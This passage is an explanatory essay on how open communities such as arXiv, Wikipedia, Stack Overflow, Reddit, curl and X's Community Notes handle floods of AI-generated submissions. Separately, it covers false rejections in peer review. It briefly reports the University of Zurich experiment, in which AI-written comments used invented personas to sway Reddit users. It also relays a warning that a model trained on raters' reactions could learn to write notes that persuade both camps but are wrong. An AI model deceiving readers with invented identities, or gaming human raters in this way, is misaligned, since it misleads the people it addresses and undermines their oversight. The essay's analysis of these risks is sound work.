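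Suppose 80 people from one camp and 20 from the other rate two notes, "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and the overall average rating is 0.25. Note A gets 76 "helpful" ratings from the first camp and one from the second, while note B gets 56 and 14. Note A wins a majority vote by 77 to 70. Leaving aside rater effects and the penalty, a note's effect in the model is the mean of the two camps' approval rates minus the average rating. Note A's approval rates are 95% and 5%, which average 50%, so its note effect is 0.25 and the viewpoint match explains the rest. Note B's approval rate is 70% in both camps, so its note effect is 0.45 and it appears.

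Suppose someone adds 900 fake raters to the larger camp, all in favour of note A. Its overall approval reaches 98%, but its note effect rises only to 0.27, because the fake raters don't raise approval in the other camp. Adding ten fake raters to the smaller camp instead would raise approval there from 5% to 37% and the note effect to 0.41, enough for the note to appear.

To get into the smaller camp, a fake rater first has to rate many other notes the way that camp does, which takes time and often means voting against the attacker's own side. X also requires contributors to have an account at least six months old and a verified phone number. Requiring agreement between opposed camps therefore makes a hasty attack nearly useless, but AI agents could cheaply run accounts that build up the needed rating history over time. The method also works against honest users, since an accurate note doesn't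 appear if one camp dislikes what it says.

In July 2025 X began a pilot that let developers register AI note writers. These AI writers can propose notes but not rate them, and their notes are labeled. Human raters decide which ones appear, under the same scoring model as for human-written notes. In February 2026 X added collaborative notes, in which an AI system drafts a note at a contributor's request and revises it as people rate it and suggest changes.

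These rules leave rating to people, but they increase the raters' work. If volunteers supply 100,000 ratings a week, 5,000 notes would get 20 ratings each, but 50,000 notes would get only two each, below the required minimum of five. Haiwen Li and colleagues, some of whom run Community Notes at X, raised this problem in a 2025 paper that supported admitting AI writers. Requiring agreement between opposed camps makes ratings hard to fake with extra accounts, but both camps can make the same mistake. Li and colleagues also warned that a model trained on raters' reactions could learn to write notes that persuade both camps but are wrong.

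### Invitations and vouches

Other communities control who joins instead of how votes count. Lobsters, a link-sharing site for programmers, generally admits people only when a member invites them, and publishes a tree of who invited whom. If ten spam accounts trace back to one member, the moderators can remove them together and look at the member who let them in. As Douceur's argument implies, a spammer needs to fool only one member, but every account the spammer adds can be traced to that first invitation.

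The programmer Raph Levien built an earlier system for Advogato, a site for free-software developers. Members certified one another, and a formula spread trust from a few starting accounts, limiting how much could pass through each member. *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (Levien, 2004) describes running it on the live site.

In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch for open-source projects, which publish their code and accept changes from strangers. He argued that having to understand a project before contributing used to make people screen themselves, and that AI tools had ended this. With Vouch, a project's maintainers keep a text file of people they vouch for and people they denounce. Each project decides what an outsider can do without a vouch. A project can also read other projects' lists, so someone trusted in one project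 doesn't have to start again in another. arXiv similarly asks some new authors for an endorsement from an established one.

When projects share lists of trusted and denounced contributors, a careless vouch in one project can let a contributor into several others, and an unfair denouncement can keep a contributor out. Vouching also does little against a patient attacker. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on XZ Utils, a compression program found in most Linux systems, and became one of its maintainers. That record would have scored well under any reputation rule. In early 2024 the account added a hidden way to break into other people's computers, which an engineer discovered by chance a few weeks later.

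Institutional identifiers leave identity checks to an employer or university. ORCID gives researchers a free 16-digit number that keeps their work together when they change names or jobs. Anyone can register, and one person can register twice, so the number alone proves little. It proves more when a university confirms through ORCID that the person works there. Journals with submission quotas need something like this to stop authors posing as several people. Independent researchers have no university to vouch for them.

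### Proof of personhood

A personhood check is meant to establish that each account belongs to a different person, without necessarily identifying that person. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues set out the idea in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer, such as a government, checks a person once and gives them a digital credential. When they join a site, their device combines a secret in the credential with the site's name to produce a pseudonym. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on that site, so a ban lasts, but two sites can't compare pseudonyms to find members they have in common. This comes close to Friedman and Resnick's free, irreplaceable account. If a site accepts credentials from five issuers, though, one person may be able to hold five accounts.

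The largest private attempt is World, formerly Worldcoin, co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. It photographs people's irises with a metal sphere and checks that they have not enrolled before. By the end of 2025 it had verified more than 15 million people, roughly one internet user in 400, so a site that required its credential would turn away almost everyone.

World has also met strong objections on privacy. Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting data in March 2024, and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner did the same in May. People can't replace an iris the way they can a stolen password. In January 2025 Brazil's regulator barred the company from paying people for scans, saying that payment could undermine free consent. Poverty also weakens the check itself, because people who need money can sell or rent out their credentials. Buyers were reportedly seeking verified accounts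 as early as 2023.

From 2007, South Korea required large websites to confirm users' real identities before letting them post. The communications regulator found that the share of malicious comments fell only from 13.9% to 13.0% after a year. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users from one company's websites, and in 2012 the Constitutional Court struck the law down as a restriction on free speech.

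Checks that rely on official documents also exclude people who have none. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people lacked official proof of identity. A site could admit them if verified members vouch for them, but someone could use the same route to bring in fake accounts. Even a perfect check verifies only the person, who can still hand the account to a program that posts all day.

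## Volunteer moderators in open archives and communities

A site that knows who holds each account must still judge the quality of their posts. On most open sites, this is done by *moderators*, usually unpaid members who can remove posts and restrict the people who write them. Wikipedia, the discussion site Reddit and Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, publish immediately and let volunteers clean up afterwards. Preprint servers also rely on volunteers, but they lightly check each paper before publishing it and have traditionally refused few.

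Suppose a moderator needs five minutes to judge a post and volunteers an hour a day, enough for twelve posts. Someone who writes posts by hand might finish four in an hour, so one moderator can keep up with three such writers. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer every 30 seconds produces 120 posts in an hour, which would take ten moderators to review. The site can restore the balance only by reducing the time each review takes or by making the poster do more of the work.

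### arXiv

arXiv's founder, the physicist Paul Ginsparg, says its moderators do "career review" more than peer review. Singh (2025), an ethnographer who interviewed him for the research institute Data & Society, explains that a moderator who knew the field could tell at a glance whether an author had engaged with its methods and literature. Most papers that passed this glance went online.

Ginsparg began to worry when he saw a graph showing a spike in arXiv's rejections since 2023. He became more alarmed when his son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes it wrote a complete paper with an abstract, figures and references, and explained how to submit it to arXiv. It also advised registering with a university email address, because arXiv treated one as a sign of credibility. Ginsparg told Singh that moderators often can't spot such papers without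 reading them carefully, because the abstract and individual paragraphs look reasonable but the argument is missing.

Reading each paper carefully increases moderators' work far more than the growth in submissions does. arXiv had 205 moderators in 2023. If the same number had evenly split the 40,363 papers that arrived in September 2026, each moderator would have needed a little over three hours that month to spend one minute per paper, and nearly 33 hours to spend ten.

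The September figure comes from *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), an announcement on arXiv's blog. September submissions doubled from 9,869 in 2016 to 20,569 in 2024, then nearly doubled again by 2026. September's papers also led to almost 9,000 support tickets (requests that staff or moderators have to deal with), or about 22 per 100 papers, compared with about 14 per 100 in 2023. If arXiv counted tickets the same way in both years, which it may not have, each paper now causes more work on average.

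arXiv has tightened its rules four times since the autumn of 2025. On 31 October that year its computer science section stopped considering review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review, as *Attention Authors* (2025) announced. Such papers used to be rare and good. The Decoder reports that many of the newer ones were little more than annotated bibliographies, which AI produces easily. With the new rule a moderator can look for proof of acceptance instead of reading the paper. But the proof has to come from journals and conferences, so arXiv is passing some of its filtering to gatekeepers who are themselves short of reviewers.

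On 21 January 2026 arXiv closed the loophole that the chatbot had recommended, which let first-time authors qualify with just a university email address. According to the science journalist Jones (2026), anyone who has not posted in a section before now needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told her that a large fraction of the fraudulent submissions were AI-generated and that the rule was meant mostly to discourage unskilled beginners. This fits Ginsparg's earlier remark to Singh that the surge came mainly from new submitters, not from long-standing authors who had changed their habits.

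In May, Thomas Dietterich, then chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit text from a language model without checking it. His examples of proof that authors hadn't checked, quoted by the technology news site 404 Media, include references to nonexistent papers and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to change a summary. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder practice to CERN Courier (2026). He said that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, that only some of them will need peer-reviewed papers, and that the restriction typically ends after three such papers.

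These signs are good evidence because almost no careful author would leave them in, but they are also very common. Reese Richardson, whose work on paper mills appeared earlier, told Times Higher Education that, by one group's estimate, thousands of manuscripts with invented references would reach arXiv every year (*Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*, 2026). Staff would have to decide each case and answer the appeals. At an hour each, 5,000 cases would fill nearly three full-time jobs, and arXiv had 21 staff in 2023. If arXiv punished only a few authors, Richardson said, the rest would have little reason to check their references.

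Software can help find the cases. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the hard part is testing each tool and building it into arXiv's systems, because AI models and authors' habits soon change and the tool stops working.

### The cap of two papers a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month and three papers in progress at once. Moderators could already slow down individual authors at their discretion. Boboris calls the general limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Dietterich, now chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were sending many poor papers, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result (quoted in Gault 2026).

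Submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). At the previous year's growth rate of about 3.7% a month, the total would have been about 41,900, so October was roughly in line with what would be expected without a cap. One month is a short test, though, and some authors may have been rushing to meet conference deadlines.

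A per-person cap restrains a few people who send many papers but does nothing about many people who send one or two. With a limit of two, October's total required at least 21,000 submitters, so much of the flow evidently comes from people the cap hardly affects.

The limit is also easy to get round, because arXiv counts a paper only against the person who uploads it. The astrophysicist who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns uploading. Five co-authors can upload ten papers a month between them and put all five names on each. A paper mill can rotate its uploaders too. The endorsement rule makes it harder to add new accounts, but an established author in the group may be able to endorse the others.

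The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects to the cap on principle. She argues that arXiv has replaced the old limit on how fast people could write papers with a rule based on the hours its volunteers can give, so moderators' time now decides how much science enters the record each month. The first to hit the limit will include researchers whose AI tools run analyses overnight, who may get from one question to the next in days, as well as a laboratory with three papers ready after two years of work or a student posting thesis chapters. Refused papers also count toward the cap, which discourages authors from trying anything a moderator might dislike.

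Avasthi also thinks arXiv is restricting the wrong people, since arXiv itself says a small share of authors cause the trouble. She notes that submissions to the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years while other categories doubled. Gault reports the sixfold rise for all of computer science, but that can't be right. Computer science already supplied over a third of arXiv's papers in 2024, and six times that number would exceed arXiv's total for 2026.

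October's record weakens her claim about the pace of science as a whole, because the cap has not yet reduced the total. The cap holds back people who have a third paper ready and no co-author to upload it. Her argument would be stronger if arXiv closed the co-author loophole, since the cap would then restrict many more people.

She proposes instead sorting papers by their *provenance*, the trail of raw data, code and version histories that real work leaves behind. Papers with a trail that others can inspect would go online quickly, and the rest would wait for a closer look. This would suit experiments and software, but historians and pure mathematicians have much less of a trail to show. Someone at arXiv would also have to build and maintain the checks.

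### SocArXiv

SocArXiv, an archive for the social sciences, is far smaller. It accepted 3,162 new papers in 2025, 20% more than the year before. Its volunteers do not divide the work by subject, so every moderator sees every submission. Moderators look at each paper before it appears and aim to post it within three days, according to the archive's *Moderation Policy*.

In November 2025 SocArXiv changed its rules so it could refuse papers faster. It began requiring a public ORCID, the free researcher number described earlier, which proves little but adds a step. It stopped taking papers in the arts and humanities, where it had no expert moderators and was receiving much of the junk. Then it paused new papers about AI itself, except those a journal had accepted and, case by case, empirical studies of AI in society.

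Moderators can apply a rule about subject in seconds, but they might need half an hour to decide whether a fluent paper on AI has any substance. SocArXiv's pause on AI papers also turned away honest authors, though most of them could post elsewhere. The archive still kept growing, accepting 355 new papers in the 30 days to mid-February 2026, an annual rate 37% above 2025's.

The pause lasted about three months, until a written policy replaced it. Cohen, the sociologist who directs SocArXiv, says moderators will rely on their own judgement rather than defer to automated systems or enter an arms race with the people who run the machines. The archive is content to send machine-made work to aiXiv, a server that accepts it. The *AI policy* aims to avoid burnout among moderators, and warns that language models will probably absorb its rules and produce papers that follow them exactly. Human judgement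 is harder to game in that way but less consistent. Cohen promises to be fair but does not promise that every decision will follow a formula.

The engineering archive engrXiv has adapted the same policy. Its *wrap of 2025* (2025) reports nearly 1,200 preprints posted that year, up from about 640, and attributes the rise partly to AI-generated spam, which around mid-year became coherent enough to pass a casual glance. Its *AI policy* lists warning signs such as untestable claims and long discussions of methods without accompanying research. Papers with these signs wait longer for a decision. The signs concern the content of the research, so moderators can use them without knowing who or what wrote the text.

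### Wikipedia

Anyone can create or change most Wikipedia articles, but until recently deleting a bad one was slow. Editors normally had to reach agreement in a discussion lasting seven days, except in clear cases such as vandalism and advertising. If five people each spend ten minutes on that discussion, they use 50 minutes on an article that a chatbot wrote in one minute.

In August 2025 the English-language Wikipedia allowed administrators to delete some machine-written articles immediately. One editor told 404 Media, in *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, that the ability to produce bogus content quickly is a problem if there is no way "to delete it just as quickly". According to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, an article qualified if it contained a chatbot's remarks to its user, such as "Here is your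 article about", or plainly false references, such as citations of works that do not exist. Like arXiv's ban, the rule relies on signs of carelessness that anyone can verify in a minute.

In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) ran two detectors on English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024. They set each detector to flag 1% of articles from before ChatGPT, and it flagged over 5% of the new ones. The flagged articles were typically of lower quality, and many promoted their subject or took one side of a controversy.

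Wiki Education, a non-profit that helps students and scholars write for Wikipedia, checked its participants' articles in early 2026. The AI detector Pangram flagged 178 of about 3,000 articles written since 2022. Only 7% of the flagged articles cited sources that didn't exist, while more than two-thirds cited real sources that didn't support the sentences citing them. An editor has to find and read the source to notice this, so the fast rule would have missed most of the bad articles Pangram flagged.

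Wikipedia now largely prohibits using language models to write or rewrite article text. An earlier guideline, which the volunteers' page *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* describes, applied only to using them to write new articles from scratch.

Presumptive removal reduces the volunteers' workload more. Once editors have established that someone has a history of AI use, they can assume that a series of that person's contributions breaks the rules. According to *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, anyone may then undo the edits without reviewing them, and may propose deleting articles that the person wrote almost alone. Before restoring any of the material, an editor has to check that the sources are reliable and support it, and rewrite it where necessary.

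If one account has added 60 passages and each would take 20 minutes to verify, checking them all would take 20 hours, while undoing them might take one. Some of the passages will be accurate, and Wikipedia loses those unless somebody checks them. This is a reasonable trade for an encyclopedia, because a missing paragraph harms readers less than a false one with a convincing footnote.

### Stack Overflow

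Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, five days after the chatbot came out. Its moderators explained that too many of the answers were wrong, though they looked right and took almost no effort to post. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 of the site's questions with the human ones and found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's. In a small trial, programmers overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

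The volunteers and the company fought over how to enforce the ban. In May 2023 the company told moderators that, in most cases, they should stop removing posts solely because they suspected AI use, because it believed they were wrongly suspending honest newcomers. Many moderators stopped work from June until August, when the two sides agreed on what evidence moderators could use. The dispute was about false accusations, which are likely when detectors are used on posts written mostly by people, because of the base rates.

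The site also lost users, which the ban could not prevent. Programmers could now ask a chatbot instead of posting a question. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where it was less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to those sites. The quality of posts, judged by votes, had not changed noticeably. New questions fell from around 200,000 a month in 2014 to about 4,000 in December 2025, though the decline began well before ChatGPT.

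The steep fall in activity is therefore poor evidence that AI posts ruined the site. If AI posts had driven people away, the quality of posts should have dropped before or along with activity. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found no comparable decline in Reddit's programming communities and suggested that social ties kept people there. Departures affect moderation in the long run, because the volunteers who judge answers come from the people who post them.

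### Reddit

Reddit consists of many thousands of communities called subreddits, each with its own volunteer moderators and rules. In *AI Rules?*, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025) collected the rules of more than 300,000 subreddits and found that rules about AI were still uncommon but had more than doubled in about a year. Larger subreddits were more likely to have one, as were those devoted to art or celebrities.

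For *"There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing"* (2025), Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 moderators whose communities restricted AI content. They worried that it lowered quality and spoiled the social side of the community, and that they had no good way to police it. They relied on clues such as an odd style or a sudden change in how someone wrote, which took time to follow up and often misled them. Talking with members about what the community would accept helped, since members who agree with a rule need less policing. Moderators who catch only the obvious cases cannot know how many they miss, so these interviews do not measure how much AI text there is.

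An experiment by University of Zurich researchers gives a better idea of what gets past moderators. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and reward replies that change their minds. The subreddit banned undisclosed AI text, and the researchers told neither its moderators nor its members. Some comments were written in the voice of invented people, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. In their draft paper, the researchers wrote that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, and that the comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones.

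The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers gave up publishing the study, so outsiders have not fully checked the figures. Reddit's chief legal officer said the company had detected many of the fake accounts, so its systems, which have data on how accounts behave, detected more than readers did.

The accounts posted about a dozen comments a day, and the researchers read each one beforehand, so this was not a flood. The comments were also very good by the subreddit's own measure. The harm came from invented personal experiences, because readers give weight to people who say they have lived through something, and neither readers nor moderators could check those claims.

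### curl

The program curl transfers data across the internet and is installed on billions of devices. A small team led by Daniel Stenberg maintains it. From 2019 the project ran a *bug bounty*, which paid strangers a total of over $100,000 for reporting security flaws.

Then people began to report flaws that a chatbot had made up. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's reports were AI-generated junk and that only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Three or four members of the seven-person security team examined each report, and each of them spent between half an hour and three hours on it. A report therefore took at least an hour and a half of their combined time, which at 5% comes to at least 30 hours for each real flaw. They couldn't skip the doubtful reports, because any of them might have described a real hole in software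 that banks and hospitals use.

Stenberg ended the payments in January 2026 to remove the incentive for sending reports without doing the work, as he explained in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. Within a few months the junk had almost stopped. Good reports replaced it at about twice the previous year's rate, most of them from people using AI, and the share that described real vulnerabilities returned to its level before the junk arrived. AI tools had been improving over the same months, so the end of the bounty explains only part of the change. In autumn 2025, a researcher using AI code scanners had already sent the project a long list of real defects, which led to about 50 fixes.

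The maintainers were busier than before. They can close a false report once they have refuted it, but for a correct one they must write and test a fix, prepare a public warning and coordinate a release. Suppose a false report takes two hours and a correct one takes ten. A hundred reports, five of them correct, would take 240 hours, while 200 reports, 30 of them correct, would take 640. The second case is much better for curl's users but gives the volunteers nearly three times the work.

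### Why some communities coped better

Much of the difference between these communities lies in what a volunteer can settle in a minute or two.

| Community | Quick to settle | Slow or impossible to settle |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Invented references, leftover chatbot remarks | Whether a fluent argument holds together |
| SocArXiv | Subject, missing ORCID | Whether a study is worth posting |
| Wikipedia | Invented references, an editor's record of AI use | Whether a real source supports a sentence |
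| Stack Overflow | Some code that fails when run | Who wrote an answer |
| r/changemyview | Open breaches of the rules | Whether a personal story is true |
| curl | A claimed crash that nobody can reproduce | How to repair a real flaw |

Wikipedia, SocArXiv and curl have coped best so far, in that they still accept contributions from strangers and have kept out much of the junk. They wrote rules that volunteers can apply without proving that AI wrote a submission, and they made it quick to refuse one. Outsiders can also test the claims submitted to Wikipedia and curl, by checking a source or running the program. arXiv has similar rules but receives far more material, and its moderators still have to read a submission to see that it lacks an argument. r/changemyview had a clear rule but no evidence with which to enforce it.

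Rules that rely on authors making careless mistakes will probably catch less as the tools improve, since an author can have a program check every reference before submitting. A rule that requires contributors to supply proof should last longer. Wikipedia already has such a rule for removed passages, and a project like curl can ask for a test that reproduces the flaw. This is harder on beginners, who may not know how to produce the proof, and it only reduces the time maintainers spend judging reports, since they still have to fix the flaws.

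## Good work that filters lose

Quotas, monthly caps and quick removal make a filter stricter, and a stricter filter usually rejects more good work along with the bad. These false rejections leave few traces, so researchers have looked for them by following rejected papers for years or by asking two groups to judge the same paper independently.

### Papers that leading medical journals refused

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to the Annals of Internal Medicine, the BMJ or The Lancet about ten years earlier. The three journals published 62 of them, and other journals later published 757 of the rest. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014) reports that the 62 received more citations on average than the 757, and that papers rejected after review received more than papers rejected without review. But the three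 journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers, 12 of them without review.

This sounds worse than it is, because the journals had accepted only 62 of the 819 papers that were published somewhere. If citations had nothing to do with the editors' decisions, only about one of the 14 most-cited papers would be an accepted one, and there would be roughly a one-in-three chance that none was. The editors were fairly good at telling ordinary papers apart, but they did no better than chance at the very top, even though publication in a famous journal itself tends to attract citations.

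Citations are also only a rough guide to what a journal should have printed. An editor at the BMJ pointed out that a good biotechnology study may fall outside a clinical journal's subject. Siler wondered whether editors were wary of unconventional research. *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, found that reviewers' recommendations had little to do with how novel a paper was, although novel papers received more citations a year later. That finding is about reviewers, so Siler could still be right about editors, who made most of the refusals in the medical study.

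Other evidence is more favorable to gatekeepers. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports that few papers rejected by ecology journals went on to outperform the typical article in the journal that had rejected them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rejected papers, because most ended up in less prominent journals. *What does peer review know?* describes a study of papers rejected by leading journals in economics, where drafts circulate before publication. Those with better reviews still received more citations than those with worse ones, so the reviewers had noticed real differences between the papers.

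For most authors, a false rejection delays publication. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* found that 73% of the papers one journal rejected were published elsewhere about nine months later.

Editors' personal tastes may explain less of the loss of good work than authors suspect. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (Fourie, 2026) cites Krieger, Myers and Stern (2025) as evidence that editors' discretion changes what gets published less than people often assume. But their study looked at which subjects top biomedical journals cover, and journals with a steady mix of subjects can still pick the wrong papers within each one.

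### The same papers, judged twice

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 NeurIPS conference, wanted to know how much luck its decisions involved. As they describe in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), they had two committees separately review about 170 of the 1,678 submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated this at the 2021 conference with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23%. Two committees accepting papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35%. For every 1,000 papers, the results work out as follows:

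| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 112 | 115 |
| First committee rejects | 115 | 658 |

Half the accepted list would therefore change if the conference ran its reviewing again. The experiment can't show which committee was right, and many of the disputed papers were borderline. Each committee's area chair, who recommended its decision, had noted whether that decision could have gone either way. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted disagreements over such papers as agreements, the disagreement rate fell to 16%. But on 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

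Being more selective would have made the two committees agree less. If the conference had accepted only the papers picked for talks or special mention, about 3% of the total, one committee would have accepted 29 papers and the other 25, with three in common. If it had accepted about a third of the papers instead of 23%, the share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected would have fallen from 51% to 43%.

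A conference that accepts the same number of papers while submissions keep rising becomes more selective every year. This is likely to make its decisions more arbitrary, even if its reviewers are as careful as before. If reviewers also become less accurate, the combined effect hurts strong papers most. In the ICLR simulations described near the start, a paper in the top tenth became nearly twice as likely to be rejected over four years.

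### What a famous name does

A reviewer with too little time may use the author's name as a shortcut. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, measured how much a name matters with a finance paper that two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written together. Smith won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations. Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute, had 42. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some received a manuscript with only Smith's name, some with only Inoua's, and others with no name.

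| Name on the manuscript | Inoua | None | Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers advising rejection | 65% | 48% | 23% |
| Reviewers advising acceptance or minor changes | 10% | 24% | 59% |
| Chance that neither of two reviewers advises rejection | 12% | 27% | 60% |

The last row follows from the first. The paper was about five times as likely to get past two reviewers under Smith's name as under Inoua's. Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the information was new and that the evidence supported the conclusions, although everyone had read the same text.

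An author's name also affects whether people agree to review. Other invitations named an author at the outset, and 31% of invitees agreed when it was Smith, compared with 22% for Inoua. At those rates, an editor who needs three reviewers would have to invite about ten people for Smith and fourteen for Inoua. When journals are short of reviewers, unknown authors will probably wait longer, even if nobody means them any harm.

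The experiment used one paper and two authors who differed greatly in prominence. When the invitation named Inoua, the people who agreed to review were more lenient, so his disadvantage was smaller, and the remaining gap between him and an anonymous author could have been chance. Huber and colleagues did not vary how busy the reviewers were, so they have not shown that overload makes the bias worse. But it seems likely that it does, because a reviewer who reads less of the paper has less to weigh against the author's name. Similarly, employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to workers' records once proposals became less informative.

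Hiding names appears to help newcomers. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 computer science conferences and found fewer papers by newcomers at those where reviewers saw the authors' names, after allowing for each conference's size, age and reputation. But an author who posts a preprint loses much of this protection, because reviewers can search for the title. Huber and colleagues had to keep their paper off the internet until their experiment ended for this reason.

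### Good papers that nobody reads

Journals may also refuse papers because no reviewer is free to read them. Fourie models a journal whose reviewers judge perfectly but can read only one paper in four. The journal can refuse the rest unread or give them to a program that passes 75% of good papers and 20% of bad ones. Readers see only whether the journal accepted a paper, so the value of acceptance is how much better they expect an accepted paper to be than one the journal did not accept.

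| Good papers among 100 submitted | 20 | 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse unread papers:** good papers lost | 15 | 45 |
| Good share of accepted / refused papers | 100% / 16% | 100% / 53% |
| **Use the program:** good papers lost | 4 | 11 |
| Good share of accepted / refused papers | 58% / 5% | 89% / 25% |

When 60 of the 100 papers are good, refusing the unread ones turns away so many good papers that readers learn almost nothing from a refusal. The share of good papers is 47 percentage points higher among accepted papers than among refused ones, compared with 64 if the journal uses the program. When only 20 are good, the gap is 84 points for refusing and 52 for the program. With these figures, refusing unread papers makes acceptance more valuable than using the program does whenever fewer than 41% of submissions are good.

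A flood lowers the share of good submissions, which pushes a journal that cares about its standing towards refusing papers unread. This is when refusing them loses the most good work. Suppose reviewers can read 250 papers, chosen at random. If 200 of 1,000 submissions are good, they find 50 of the good ones. If 4,000 poor papers then arrive, they find ten. Editors choose better than at random, which is why their quick look at each paper before review is valuable. A screening program may not stay useful, since authors can run it themselves and revise their papers until they pass.

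### The case for letting everything in

An open filter avoids these losses by letting everything in. In a 2018 study of recorded music, Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel argued that this is especially valuable when nobody can predict which products people will like.

Suppose 1,000 unpublished novels include ten that readers would love, and a publisher has room for 100. If its editors could recognise the ten, they would publish them all, and letting the other 900 authors publish would add none that readers would love. If the editors chose at random, their 100 books would include one of the ten, on average. If they were three times as likely to choose a book that readers would love as any other book, they would find about three. Open publishing lets all ten reach the market, so it adds the most when editors are poor at predicting what readers will love.

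That argument depends on the new books being about as likely to succeed as the old ones. Suppose the appeal of 1,000 books follows a bell curve, and 2,000 more arrive. The table counts books one, two or three standard deviations above the original average, which could stand for decent sellers, successes and blockbusters.

| | Decent or better | Successes or better | Blockbusters |
|---|---|---|---|
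| Original 1,000 books | 159 | 23 | 1.3 |
| Plus 2,000 equally appealing books | 476 | 68 | 4.0 |
| Plus 2,000 books that are one standard deviation worse | 204 | 25 | 1.4 |

In the last row, the flood raises the number of decent books by nearly 30% but adds hardly any blockbusters. Average quality falls, though readers have more good books to choose from if they can find them.

### Books since language models

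Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, looked for this pattern among English-language ebooks on Amazon, where almost anyone can publish. New releases held at about 100,000 a month until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. The researchers ran Pangram on 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books and found that the share containing AI text rose from almost nothing in 2022 to over 60% during 2025.

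They measured a book's appeal by how many people had rated it, adjusted for how long it had been on sale. The average new book attracted fewer ratings than before. Among the top 200 new books in each category and month, appeal was no higher where releases had grown faster, but further down the rankings it was. For example, the 500th-ranked book in a fast-growing category was more appealing than the 500th had been before the flood. This closely resembles the last row of the table.

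Books with AI text received about 61% fewer ratings than books without it in the same category and month. When the researchers compared books by the same author, the gap shrank to between 35% and 40% of its original size, so most of it came from which authors used AI. The gap also narrowed between 2023 and 2025. The January version of Reimers and Waldfogel's paper describes one extreme case, an author with 456 titles and 37 ratings in total.

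They then estimated the value readers get from new books beyond what they pay. AI books raised it by 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. The 2025 figure would be 3% if readers treated books as close substitutes, and 10% if they did not. In the January version, the researchers estimated the eventual gain at between a quarter and a half. In the latest version, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, they describe it only as modest. Tripling the number of new books a month therefore made readers slightly better off. The researchers infer quality from usage, so their estimates leave out good books that nobody found.

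Authors may have done worse than readers. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked the full text of 14,419 self-published romances, thrillers and other genre novels released since 2023 for AI-generated text, and matched the books to sales records. Books with more than 25% of their text flagged as AI made up 20% of the sample and earned 11% of the revenue. The number of books selling in a calendar quarter grew 19-fold over three years, while revenue grew 9-fold.

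Those multiples exaggerate the change, because the sample starts with books from January 2023 and so has few books in its first quarter, and older titles sell less as they age. A fairer comparison uses only each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale. By that measure, revenue per selling book fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight for books with no AI text. The exception was the group containing fantasy and horror, which AI text reached latest and least. Revenue per book without AI text rose 35% there.

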